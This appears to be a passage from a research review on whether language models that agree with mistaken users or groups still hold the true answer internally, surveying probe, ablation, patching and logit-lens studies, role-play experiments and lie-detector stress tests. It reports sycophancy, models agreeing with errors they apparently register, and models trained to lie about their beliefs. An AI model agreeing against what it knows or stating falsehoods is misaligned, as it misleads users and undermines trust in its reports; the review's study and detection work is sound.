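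These experiments test only whether a falsehood affects the answer to the original question. Sutradhar and Roger also asked for inferences and practical plans in their questions about a false capital of Canada, but their prompt presented the falsehood as a fact. A similar test for conformity could use the claim from seven participants that New York is farther north than Rome. The researcher would then ask which city has the shorter day on 21 June, when days are longer farther north. The model should answer Rome if it uses the claim, and New York if it relies on the correct latitudes or merely copies the participants' answer.

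A model may accept the claim but get the astronomy wrong, so the result needs a comparison. Another version of the prompt could tell the model to assume, for the sake of a puzzle, that New York is farther north. In an invented example, the model says Rome in 2 of 100 runs with no claim in the prompt, 90 runs when told to assume the claim, and 46 runs after reading the seven answers. The participants' claim then has half the effect of the explicit assumption, since (46 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 0.5.

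The version with the assumption also shows that a model can reason from a falsehood 90 times out of 100 without believing it. To test for belief, the researcher could say that the puzzle or exercise is over and ask for help with a real decision, such as which city would give a photographer more daylight on that date. Only a model that believes the claim should still rely on it.

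## Internal evidence that a model keeps the true answer

A model's reasoning and actions can match its false answer whether or not it still has the true one. Researchers with access to the model's internal states can look for the true answer there while the model gives the false one. Finding it would support public compliance, while finding that the falsehood had replaced it would support private acceptance. Nearly all studies that do this put the model under pressure from a single user or source rather than a group.

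### How researchers read and change internal states

For each word or piece of a word in the prompt, a model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Parts of the layer called attention heads bring in information from earlier words. Another part, the MLP, then processes each list separately. The model computes the start of its answer from the list at the last word of the prompt, so that list matters most.

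A researcher who wants a probe that detects false statements can train one in three steps:

1. Give the model a few hundred statements, half of them false, and save its internal state at one layer after each.
2. Have a program find weights, w, and a constant, b, that separate the saved states. For a state h, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is false as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h is the sum of the numbers in the state, each multiplied by its weight.
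3. Test the probe on new statements.

An accurate probe shows that the model's state contains information that predicts the property, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) explains for probes that detect sycophancy. But the model may not use that information, just as an engine's noise can reveal its speed without affecting it.

Researchers can test whether a component such as an attention head affects a model's answer by running the same prompt again with the head's output set to zero, or to its average, and checking whether the answer changes. In a related method called patching, they replace the output with what the same head produced for another prompt, such as one without the user's opinion. If the correct answer returns, the head's original output helped cause the false answer.

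Researchers can also check which answer a model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A model normally converts its final internal state into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer. It can miss information that is present in a form the conversion cannot handle.

### The same heads for false statements and mistaken users

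*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used probes, silencing and layer readings to test whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user has failed to notice the mistake. The main analysis covered twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

In one set of prompts, a user stated a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" The belief was right in half the prompts. In another set, the model judged whether a statement was true or false, and no user expressed a belief. The two sets covered different facts.

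Pandey measured how much each attention head's average output differed between wrong and right beliefs, and then between false and true statements, and listed the heads with the largest differences for each comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, each list contained 15 heads, and 13 were on both, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, between 40 and 87 percent of the listed heads were on both lists.

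The overlap seems to depend on whether the task requires judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed at 13 heads when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that required this, but fell to 5 with one that didn't. Many of the same heads also responded when a prompt told the model to lie.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads. For the two Llama models in the table, this meant replacing their outputs with averages rather than zeros.

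| Model | Heads silenced | Agreement with mistaken users | Accuracy on separate true-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 208 | Rose from 28% to 81% | 69% before, 70% after |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 1,152 | Fell by 61 points | 50% before and after |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57 of 5,120 | Rose by 3.5 points, which could be chance | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 of 5,120 | Rose by 3 points, which could be chance | – |

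Silencing the heads changed how often Gemma agreed with mistaken users. It then agreed with most of them, but could still judge statements as well as before when nobody had expressed a belief. This supports compliance, since a model that agreed only because it couldn't recognise falsehoods should also have become worse at judging statements.

Changes in training also suggest that a model can detect a user's error and still agree with it. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, agreed with mistaken users 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the older version. Yet the two tasks still shared 51 of its 72 most responsive heads, compared with 57 in the older version. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, which cut its agreement from 28 to 2 percent. A probe that Pandey had trained to tell mistaken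 users from correct ones picked out false statements about as well after this training as before, scoring 0.836 and 0.844 respectively, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model had previously agreed because it could not detect errors, the training should have improved detection.

### What the opinion results add

Pandey repeated the comparison with matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads responded when the model agreed or disagreed with an opinion. But they changed the internal state in a direction almost at right angles to the direction for factual errors.

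This result makes it less likely that the factual signal reflects only that a user has expressed a view or that the model is about to agree, since either should have produced a similar direction for opinions. It also shows that finding the same heads in two tasks is weak evidence that they have the same function in both, so the direction of their output matters too.

Silencing the heads shared with the opinion task had small, opposite effects in two models. Gemma-2-2B leaned slightly more towards agreement, while Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 points less often. Pandey's factual results therefore may not apply to models debating a promotion or a climate bill, where there is no error to detect.

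### Whether the model registers the error when it gives in

Pandey concludes that when these models agree with a mistaken user, they "register the error and agree anyway." The experiments show that the models often distinguish mistaken users from correct ones, but they don't show that the models do so in the cases where they agree with a mistaken user.

The main comparison averaged the signal over all prompts with a mistaken user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with the user in 28 percent of these cases, so the signal could have come entirely from the other 72 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal is 10 when the model detects an error and 0 when it does not. If the model detected none of the errors in the cases where it agreed and all of them in the rest, the average would still be 7.2. To test whether the model detects the error when it agrees, Pandey would have to measure the signal separately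 in those cases.

The silencing result is compatible with this alternative. It shows that Gemma-2-2B tends to agree when the error signal is missing. Perhaps the signal was also missing or weak in the 28 percent of cases where the model agreed without any intervention.

Some of the agreement may also occur because the model doesn't know the answer. Guessing on true-or-false statements gives 50 percent accuracy, so 69 percent is not high. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew only about 38 percent of the answers.

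In one logit-lens analysis, Pandey separated cases where the model agreed from cases where it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between the two was largest before the final layer and then shrank. Pandey interprets this as the model working out the correct answer and overriding it late. But if the model had noticed the error equally well in both kinds of case, the two should have looked similar until the override began. The large difference in earlier layers may mean that the model had noticed the error in only one kind. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference did not peak before the final layer.

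The result for Qwen3-8B is a more direct problem for Pandey's account. Silencing the shared heads made the model agree less with mistaken users, which should not happen if those heads help it resist them. The model's accuracy did not change, but this is uninformative because it was already no better than guessing.

In the 70-billion-parameter models, Pandey got a clearer result from removing the whole direction associated with a mistaken user from the internal states than from silencing individual heads. Agreement rose by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1 and 27 in Llama-3.3. Larger models may therefore use a similar signal but spread it over more components.

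### Where the user's opinion takes over

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the correct answer and the user's answer competed across a model's layers. The study gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Adding a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was wrong, led the models to choose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average.

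For each layer, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate how strongly the model favoured an option:

decision score = (option's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The score ranks the answer options from 1 for the leading option to 0 for the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it contained one.

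Wang and colleagues describe the user's opinion as overriding what the model has learned. However, their layer readings show that the correct answer never gained a strong lead when the user had expressed an opinion. The opinion seems to have prevented the correct answer from emerging, rather than making the model give it up after reaching it.

The patching experiment doesn't resolve this. Replacing the internal state at Llama's last layer with the state from a prompt without an opinion reduced agreement with the user. But the state there already largely determines the answer, so replacing it is close to replacing the answer itself.

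*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines only questions that a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly after the user gave an opinion, because the true answer might be hidden in these cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of attention heads carried the user's opinion to the last word of the prompt from around layer 12. Other heads selected an answer from layer 17 onwards. Silencing the earlier heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

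Probes found the user's answer in the output of the opinion heads, but little trace of the correct one. The heads that selected the answer carried the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer when it did. The model seems to retrieve the answer the user suggests, rather than retrieving the correct answer and then hiding it, though the correct answer remains available.

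The opinion heads did more than copy words. Chen and colleagues also had the user describe the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element." Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named an option by its letter, even though repeating the user's words would not have given the wrong answer.

The best evidence that the model kept the true answer came from a different kind of pressure, in which the user replied "Are you sure?" to a correct answer without suggesting an alternative. A largely different set of heads mattered in this case. Several of them carried the correct answer, and patching showed that they helped push the model away from it. But the model had just given that answer, so the heads may have carried its earlier reply rather than its knowledge of the truth. Putting a false answer in the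 model's earlier turn would test this. If the heads then carried the false answer, they would be tracking what the model had said.

### A disputed case of erasure

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Pandey in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three models questions from medical licensing exams, followed by a hint that someone with a certain level of training favoured a wrong option. They trained probes to identify the correct option from the models' internal states when no hint was given. On questions where a physician's hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from more than 90 percent to about 5 percent in the later layers. They say that the hint had erased the correct answer.

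With four options, a probe that found no information would still be right about 25 percent of the time. This probe was right only 5 percent of the time, so it was consistently choosing a wrong option, probably the physician's. In its training data, the correct option was usually also the one the model was about to give, so the probe may have learned to detect the coming answer. That answer changed, but the model may have kept the knowledge behind it. Training a probe on prompts with wrong hints, where the correct answer and the coming answer differ, could help find that knowledge.

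One of the paper's own examples suggests that a model can still know the correct answer when it gives a wrong one. Gemma-2-9B reasoned correctly that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine. After a physician's hint, it wrote the same reasoning but chose an option that listed high bicarbonate.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) also argue against a general loss of knowledge in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They found that persuasive text redirects a few attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to. In a Llama 3 model, the output of the most important head, in layer 17, switched from the correct option to the one the text supported. However, a head that only passes on a choice would switch in the same way whether the model had been convinced or was ignoring what it knew.

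In Llama 3 models, Wang, Chen, Joswin, Sun and their colleagues all find that the answer changes within a few layers of layer 17. They disagree on whether the true answer is still present in another form.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters who holds the opinion. They had either the user or a third person claim expertise and favour the same wrong answer. All seven models agreed with the wrong answer more often when the prompt said "I believe" than when it said "they believe", by 13.6 percent on average.

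The extra agreement with the user looks more like sycophancy than informational influence, as it did in Atwell and colleagues' comparison of users with third parties. Wang and colleagues also found that users who claimed to be experts had almost the same effect as users who claimed to be beginners, with a difference of at most 4.4 percent in any model. If the models had treated the opinions as evidence, the claimed experts should have had a larger effect.

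But Joswin and colleagues found a large effect of expertise. With a wrong hint from a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B kept only 15 percent of its correct answers, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. Their hints were all in the third person and came after the question, and the job titles were directly relevant to the medical questions. So expertise can make no difference to a model in one kind of prompt and a large difference to the same model in another, and third-person hints are not always weak.

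### A single layer that controls agreement

Noël (2026), in *Belief Without Justification*, found an even more concentrated effect by changing the weights. Any table of weights can be split into patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the strongest patterns in a single MLP table reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening them raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. Mistral-7B was the exception, as Noël had predicted from its weights, because the patterns involved in agreement were spread more widely.

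In a companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that weakening the patterns too much can also affect other abilities. But weakening them by a suitable amount made Gemma-4-E2B less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

If so much agreement depends on one layer, a model's deference can change without retraining its knowledge. That fits Noël's description of a conflict between truthfulness and compliance. But the layer might control how much weight the model gives to a user's statement as evidence. Reducing the layer's effect would then make the user's statement less influential rather than make the model more likely to state an answer it already held.

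The same difficulty affects every experiment that restores the correct answer by blocking the user's influence. Removing the user's opinion from a model's internal states is much like asking again in a new session, where the correct answer should return whether the model had complied or been convinced.

### A shared basis for users and groups

Of these researchers, only Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, directly compare a mistaken user with a mistaken group. Across 15 models, yielding to one authoritative user was moderately correlated with yielding to three agents who agreed with one another. Differences in one explained about 31 percent of the differences in the other.

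Zhang and Chen then made two-dimensional plots of the internal states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that both kinds of pressure moved these states away from the neutral state, in directions less than 90 degrees apart, and concluded that sycophancy and conformity share a "compliance subspace."

Any angle below 90 degrees is acute, so this is a weak test. In InternLM3-8B, sycophancy moved the states mainly along one axis of the plot and conformity mainly along the other. Both prompts also contain extra text in favour of a wrong answer, which would probably produce some similarity by itself. Bito and colleagues' vectors had a related problem because they also came from comparing prompts with different wording. A useful control would be an equally long addition that favoured the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone.

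Zhang and Chen also claim that two quantities predict when a model will yield:

- S = score of the false answer under pressure − its score without pressure
- I = score of the true answer without pressure − score of the false answer without pressure

They expected the model to yield when S exceeded I. Straight lines based on S and I correctly separated yielding from resisting in 73 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. But much of this follows from the definitions, because if the true answer's score stays the same, the false answer overtakes it exactly when S exceeds I. The result would hold whether the false answer's score rose because of social pressure, evidence or repeated text.

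Their confidence results are more informative. InternLM3-8B almost never yielded when it had been fairly sure of the true answer, which is consistent with treating others' answers as evidence. Qwen2.5-7B yielded to strong group pressure more than 60 percent of the time even when it had been almost certain. Three agents' answers would rarely justify abandoning a near-certain answer, so either the model's confidence was poorly calibrated or it responded to more than the evidence.

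### Different kinds of agreement

If a single mechanism produced agreement, it should look much the same inside a model whatever prompted it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B. They placed the model in 948 social situations and gave it one of three personalities. One agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. A neutral version had none of these traits.

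The resulting texts were hard to tell apart. Another model correctly identified which of five sets of instructions had produced a reply (the three personalities, the neutral version and one that discouraged sycophancy) 57.8 percent of the time. Yet from layer 14 onwards, probes identified the three personalities perfectly from the internal states.

The probe could have achieved perfect separation by detecting the description of the personality in the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore also created the three kinds of pressure through the situation alone, and the probes were still right 96.7 percent of the time at layer 18. But a situation involving flattery contains different words from one involving a threat of conflict, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could explain the result.

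Their interventions show that a probe can find information the model doesn't need. Adding the approval-seeking pattern to neutral internal states reproduced 98 percent of the corresponding change in behaviour, but removing it from states that contained it had less than 7 percent of the effect of erasing the whole layer's state. The same was true of the other two patterns, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the behaviour. It also used largely the same attention heads for all three patterns.

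Jain and colleagues therefore give better evidence for differences in what the model represents than for three separate mechanisms. All three personalities also agree with the user for social reasons. To separate compliance from acceptance, the study would have needed to compare them with a character who agrees because the user's evidence is convincing.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares agreement on facts with agreement on opinions. In each conversation, the user pushed back after the assistant had either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on a matter of opinion. Baez and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the model gave in, then tested each probe on both kinds of conversation, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

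| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A probe trained on one kind of agreement worked almost as well on the other in Gemma, but lost much of its accuracy in Llama. The average change in internal state when the model gave in on facts also pointed in nearly the same direction as the change for opinions in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84), but not in Llama (−0.11).

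Baez and colleagues then added these changes to the models' internal states in varying amounts. In Llama, the factual change could shift the rate at which the model gave in on facts by 22 percentage points, while the opinion change shifted it by 11. In Gemma, each change worked about equally well on both kinds of conversation. So the difference between the models affects behaviour as well as what a probe can detect.

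The probes used internal states from the end of each reply, after the model had already agreed or disagreed, so they may have detected features of the finished text rather than the reason the model gave in. Even so, the difference between Gemma and Llama makes it risky to assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another. This difference also complicates Pandey's finding that factual errors and opinions have nearly perpendicular directions. However, Pandey compared users who were right with users who were wrong on factual questions, rather than cases where the model gave in with cases where it resisted.

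### What small models and short prompts leave open

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, including several released in 2024. The most capable models today are much larger, and their developers don't publish the weights that outside researchers would need for such experiments. Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models are the nearest substitute, and they behaved differently from the small ones. In the larger models, silencing a few heads had no clear effect, and there was no sign of a correct answer that peaked before the final layer.

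The prompts were also short, usually with one claim or one round of pushback, and often required a single letter or a yes-or-no reply. Such replies are easy to measure but give the model little opportunity to reason from the falsehood. A model could represent the user's answer as the next letter to produce without using it in any further inference.

A stronger experiment would combine these methods with a test that varies who will see the model's answer. The researcher would show the model a group's wrong answers to questions it reliably gets right, and measure the error signal only when the model repeats the falsehood. Public compliance predicts that the signal will remain strong in those cases, and that strengthening it further will make the model tell the truth more often. Private acceptance predicts a weak signal regardless of who will see the answer.

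Such a test would still work only if the signal meant the same thing in each context. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal distinction between true and false can reverse over a long conversation, so a probe trained on isolated statements may be misleading there even if it is reliable after one wrong opinion.

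## Internal evidence that a conversation changes what a model treats as true

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model still distinguishes true answers from false ones internally after asserting falsehoods in a conversation. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, still made this distinction for general science, but the distinction reversed for the subject of the conversation. At first sight, this looks like private acceptance, which would conflict with Pandey's claim that models register an error even when they agree with it.

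### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer. They removed ambiguous questions by hand and balanced the answers, so a probe that had only learned to detect the word "yes" would do no better than guessing. The general questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

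The researchers put each question into the context twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", as though the model had just given that answer, and recorded the model's internal state at the answer word. They trained a probe on 90 percent of the general questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and tested it on the other 10 percent. Scoring both answers shows how the model represents even an answer it would never give.

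They summarised each set of questions with a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, and a higher score means the probe classifies the answer as more factual. An invented example uses a set of two questions. Before a conversation, the true answers score 3 and 1 and the false ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 2 = 7. Afterwards, the true answers score −1 and 0 and the false ones 2 and 1, so the margin is −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means the probe now scores the false answers as more factual overall than the true ones.

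The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, which was useful because one conversation moved all the answers somewhat towards the non-factual side. But a sum can hide disagreement between questions, since one question with a margin of 5 outweighs two with margins of −1. The researchers therefore also plotted the true and false answers separately, and the reversal was still clear.

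### Opposite day

A simple game made such a probe misleading. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including a reply that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The probe distinguished true from false answers less well after the announcement, and its classifications reversed after the examples. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a smaller model from another company, showed the same pattern less clearly.

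The probe had probably learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally also the true one. It seems less plausible that the model had come to believe there are corporate headquarters at the South Pole. For their main results, Lampinen and colleagues therefore used a new probe, trained on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, with answers labelled by the facts in both cases. To succeed, this probe had to find something that stayed the same when the expected reply was reversed.

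### After two long conversations

One conversation, taken from earlier research by Shanahan and Singler, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some religious traditions) and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had. The table gives the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly.

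| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model was not just confused about the subjects of the conversations. The probe's margin changed in the same way, staying positive for the general questions and becoming negative for the questions about consciousness and chakras.

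The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably separate true from false answers, starting about a third of the way through the model. Pandey and Wang and colleagues instead described a late override, in which the true answer is displaced only in later layers. However, they took readings before the model answered. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs with an answer already in place, so their layer-by-layer results do not show how the model arrives at an answer.

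The consciousness result is the weaker of the two. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 22 questions, with correct answers falling from 19 to 8. The scoring also counts denying conscious experience as the factual answer, although philosophers dispute what would make a machine conscious. The questions about chakras have clearer answers, and the model answered all of them wrong.

The chakras conversation also lowered accuracy on questions about the model's identity, from 90.0 to 63.3 percent, but barely affected accuracy on science questions. Playing a god would give the model a reason to change its answers about what it is, whereas only accepting some claims about chakras would not.

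### Replays, stories and a debate

Gemma's internal states might have changed only because someone else's words replaced its own replies. To check this, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as its replies allowed. The readings still reversed in much the same way.

Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. When the user asked for science fiction and the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious had a larger effect. Long text about a false idea is therefore not enough to reverse the reading.

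In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's readings swung back and forth depending on which side it was speaking for.

The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user said that the model had been under evaluation and asked it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the scripted response criticised those replies for reinforcing misleading ideas. The margin for the chakras questions moved a long way back towards the true answers but did not become clearly positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

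The Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters showed a similar but weaker reversal. The one with 4 billion hardly changed, perhaps because it was worse at following a long conversation.

### A changed belief or a part in a conversation

The reversal could mean that the conversation changed what the model believed, or that its internal states adjusted to the role it was playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, noting that the readings followed the side the model was arguing, a critical exchange partly reversed them, explicit fiction had little effect, and replayed conversations had about the same effect as real ones.

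The debate is the best of these reasons. A model that had weighed the arguments should have settled on a conclusion, or at least shifted less as arguments accumulated on both sides. It would have had no reason to reverse its conclusion each time the speaker changed.

The others would also make sense if the model had changed its belief. A sensible reader does not treat science fiction as evidence about the sun. A replayed conversation contains the same arguments as a real one, so it might persuade equally well. The critical exchange ended the mystical role, but it also included the criticism that the model's earlier claims were misleading, which is a reason to stop believing them. A cleaner test would end the role without commenting on the claims, for example by saying, "That conversation is finished. I need help with a school science worksheet."

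Geng and colleagues found that models' actions changed along with their stated positions after long conversations. This behavioural evidence is also inconclusive, because the study did not examine internal states and a model can follow a role in its actions as well as its words.

### Context as evidence about who is speaking

A Bayesian account connects the two interpretations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) proposed that each example in a prompt is evidence for a hidden "concept", such as a particular personality, and that the model answers according to the concept that has become most probable.

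They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. The model read up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant with, say, a psychopathic personality answered whether it would say a given statement. The fitting answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so copying the most common word would not have worked. The researchers also used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal states to push them towards the personality. Their formula is

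log-odds of the personality = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where b reflects how likely the personality was at the start, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α describes how quickly further examples lose value. The last term is the effect of steering with strength m.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The log-odds after N examples are then −6 + √N. The probability of an answer that fits the personality is about 2 percent after 4 examples, 12 percent after 16, 50 percent after 36 and 88 percent after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would move the halfway point from 36 examples to 16. A conversation could therefore seem harmless for a long time before the model's answers changed quickly.

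The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting it. But they fitted it to behaviour and had no separate measure of what the model treated as true. The formula also worked when the examples used the wrong labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. A model that learns this labelling has learned a rule, as it would in a game of opposite day, and need not have changed what it treats as true about the news. "Belief" in this account therefore covers rules and roles as well as facts.

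The account suggests that each mystical reply in the chakras conversation is evidence that the assistant is a mystic, whether or not it is also evidence about chakras. A simple running total of evidence would not explain the debate results. The evidence should roughly cancel out after equal numbers of turns on each side, yet the readings followed the current speaker. To account for this, the model would need to keep a separate estimate for each speaker.

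### What the probe may be reading

Both interpretations assume that the probe tracks something like truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers trained probes on the internal states of a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, using plain statements about animals, cities and other subjects. At the last layer, the probes classified scientific statements, which were not in their training data, with 82.6 percent accuracy. On negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8 percent. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 52.6 percent.

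Better training data can fix a problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a more general one. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to share other properties. They may all be true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth. Their list of such properties includes "Sentence is believed by person X."

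This possibility fits Lampinen and colleagues' results well. In the opposite-day prompt, the speaker says false things but presumably still knows the truth. Training a probe with that prompt therefore keeps it from tracking what the speaker says, but it could still track what the speaker believes. If the speaker later becomes a mystic, such a probe would reverse its output on claims about chakras but not on claims about science, even if the model kept a separate record of the facts.

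von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed that some probes do make this mistake. In one test, the prompt describes a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The researchers then compared a probe's scores for the replies "42" and "13". On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words always preferred the answer that the character believed.

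They avoided the error by adding training examples in which an instruction demands the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. They trained the probe on both answers, labelled by whether each was factually correct. The probe then ranked the correct answer above the character's in 99.9 percent of comparisons on the same model. A probe can therefore distinguish the truth from a described person's belief, at least when one sentence supplies that belief. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training is similar, but nobody has tried the Nora test on their probe.

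Levinstein and Herrmann also required evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily test for this, because they took their readings after the model had answered.

There is some evidence that other models use the directions that probes associate with truth. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of statements such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet." They changed the model's internal state for the first statement along such a direction and checked whether the probe's reading for the second changed accordingly. Their results suggest that models rely partly on these directions to infer one statement from another. But the readings also responded to unrelated sentences, which should have had no effect.

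Asking a model a question can change what the researcher is trying to measure. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about guessing games in which researchers interrupt a model to ask what secret it has chosen. The reply shows which secret the model favours after reading the question, and it may have favoured a different one before. Lampinen and colleagues likewise could not rule out that a sudden factual question changed the role the model was playing.

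In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models revealed their beliefs in their written reasoning and relied on them in other tasks, which gave independent evidence of what they believed. Detectors that worked on ordinary prompted lies, including two probes, did much worse on these models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

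None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, so whether models do this is an empirical question. The probe shows that the conversation changed far more in Gemma than its final "yes" or "no", but the probe alone cannot show whether the change concerned the world or the speaker.

### Whether role adoption is a form of acceptance

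Role adoption and private acceptance may be less distinct than they look. Kelman's patient believes the therapist's view while thinking about their relationship, so identification is a temporary form of acceptance. It contrasts only with internalization, in which the new view no longer depends on the relationship.

A conversation stops affecting a model once its text is removed from the context, so the test is whether the falsehood fades while the arguments for it are still there. As Kelman's condition predicts, Gemma's readings moved back towards the truth after the critical exchange, even though the whole chakras conversation was still in the context. They did not recover completely, so either some of the role survived the exchange or some of the claims had persuaded the model independently of the role.

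Other roles are only performances, as when an actor plays a flat-earther. To tell the actor apart from Kelman's patient, a researcher has to look for the true belief while the person is still in the role.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing any of 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin, made a model's internal state treat outdated beliefs as true, such as the idea that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. In Llama 3.3 70B, 3 methods had little effect: a prompt describing the person, up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the person's life, and extra training on replies in character. The model's internal state treated falsehoods the person would have believed as somewhat less false than other falsehoods, but they remained outside the range of true statements.

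The model's behaviour matched the probe results. After the extra training, Llama defended the person's outdated beliefs in only 14.2 percent of cases when the user asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. This looks like acting, because identification should have kept the belief in place for as long as the role lasted.

A more thorough method, Open Character Training, came closer to real acceptance. It trains a model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, Llama defended the outdated beliefs 62.3 percent of the time and reasoned from them 70.1 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the model's average reading for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, these beliefs rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 after the simpler training.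 But the method changes the model's weights, so these results cannot show what a conversation alone can do.

Adopting a role can therefore leave the true belief intact or replace it for as long as the role lasts. The first case is a rival explanation to private acceptance, and it resembles compliance except that it needs no audience. The second is a temporary form of acceptance. Sturgeon and colleagues' historical characters mostly fit the first case. Gemma's mystic looks more like the second, as with Kelman's patient, if the probe measured the model's own view and not just the speaker's. Nobody tested whether the mystic would use its claims in an unrelated task or defend them when challenged.

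### Why other studies still find the true answer

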